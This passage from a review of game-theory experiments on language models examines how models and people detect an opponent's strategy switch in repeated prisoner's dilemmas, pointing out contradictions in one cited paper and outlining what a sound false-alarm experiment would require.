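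In this experiment, the model was more likely to treat an unchanged opponent as hostile later in the game, largely because of its own defections. This is close to a false accusation, although the researchers asked only what type the opponent was, not whether it had changed.

### Fast reactions and missing false alarms

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, did change the opponent's strategy midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, replacing one classical strategy with another, for example a cooperative one with a defecting one. Ten people recruited online and the best-performing language model played under the same conditions. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

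| Player and opponent | Rounds to recover | Cooperation rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed opponent | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 |
| Language model, fixed opponent | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 |
| People, opponent that switches | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Language model, opponent that switches | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |

The paper contradicts itself on the main result. In the table and the results section, the model adapts faster than people, and the abstract describes its adaptability as rivalling or surpassing theirs. The introduction says the model adapts more slowly and lists this as a contribution. The text also says people showed more long-term cooperation after the switch, but in the table the model cooperated more.

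The table lists the model as cooperating in 66.8% of rounds with a payoff of 4.01 points. Under the game's payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.66, even against someone who always cooperates, so the two columns may cover different rounds. The table also gives recovery times for opponents that never switched. If those figures measure how long a player takes to settle down in any game, more than half of each recovery time after a switch may be unrelated to the switch.

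Even if the figures were consistent, they would not show how well the players detect change, because the experiment did not count false alarms. Tit for tat, for example, reacts to a switch from cooperation to defection after one round without judging anything, but it also retaliates against every accidental defection.

None of these experiments with language models measures false alarms against a counterpart that is merely learning. Sobotka and colleagues used opponents that never learned, as did Tirapongprasert and colleagues, and the opponents in Singh and colleagues' experiments switched abruptly. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* does include an opponent that learns from each game, but it tests whether a strategy is still good enough to use in the next game, and the player may decline to choose any strategy.

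The closest measurement, described earlier, is by Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, who counted alarms while two agents were only learning their task. The agents were small reinforcement learners rather than language models, and neither could gain by defecting because both received the same payoff.

An experiment on language models would need three kinds of counterpart: one that defects only by accident, one that learns gradually, and one that switches. It would also need enough games to estimate the false alarm rate. Şenol gives the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) when no false alarm occurs in n games. Ten games without a false alarm therefore show only that the rate is below 26%, and it takes 59 such games to show that it is below 5%.

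The games would have to be longer too. The multiplicative-weights learner in the earlier example defects in only about 9% of rounds by round 30, where the games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues ended, and needs 148 rounds to reach 50%. With 59 games of 150 rounds against each kind of counterpart, the model would make 26,550 moves, about half the number of model calls that Şenol planned for the long conversations. Helm and colleagues, who studied fixed and moving limits for groups of agents, thought several hundred full simulations too expensive, so they replaced the language model with a simple rule for looking up answers and found that the agents' accuracy was nearly the same. That would not work here, because the aim is to measure the language model's judgement.

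The researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as an alarm, since a language model playing a game doesn't explicitly raise one. They could ask it after every round whether the counterpart has changed, but Sobotka and colleagues found that models' stated estimates were usually less accurate than the estimates a probe could read from their activations. Asking might also prompt the model to look for a change it would otherwise have missed. If they instead treated defection as the alarm, they would miss cases where the model noticed the change but chose to forgive it.
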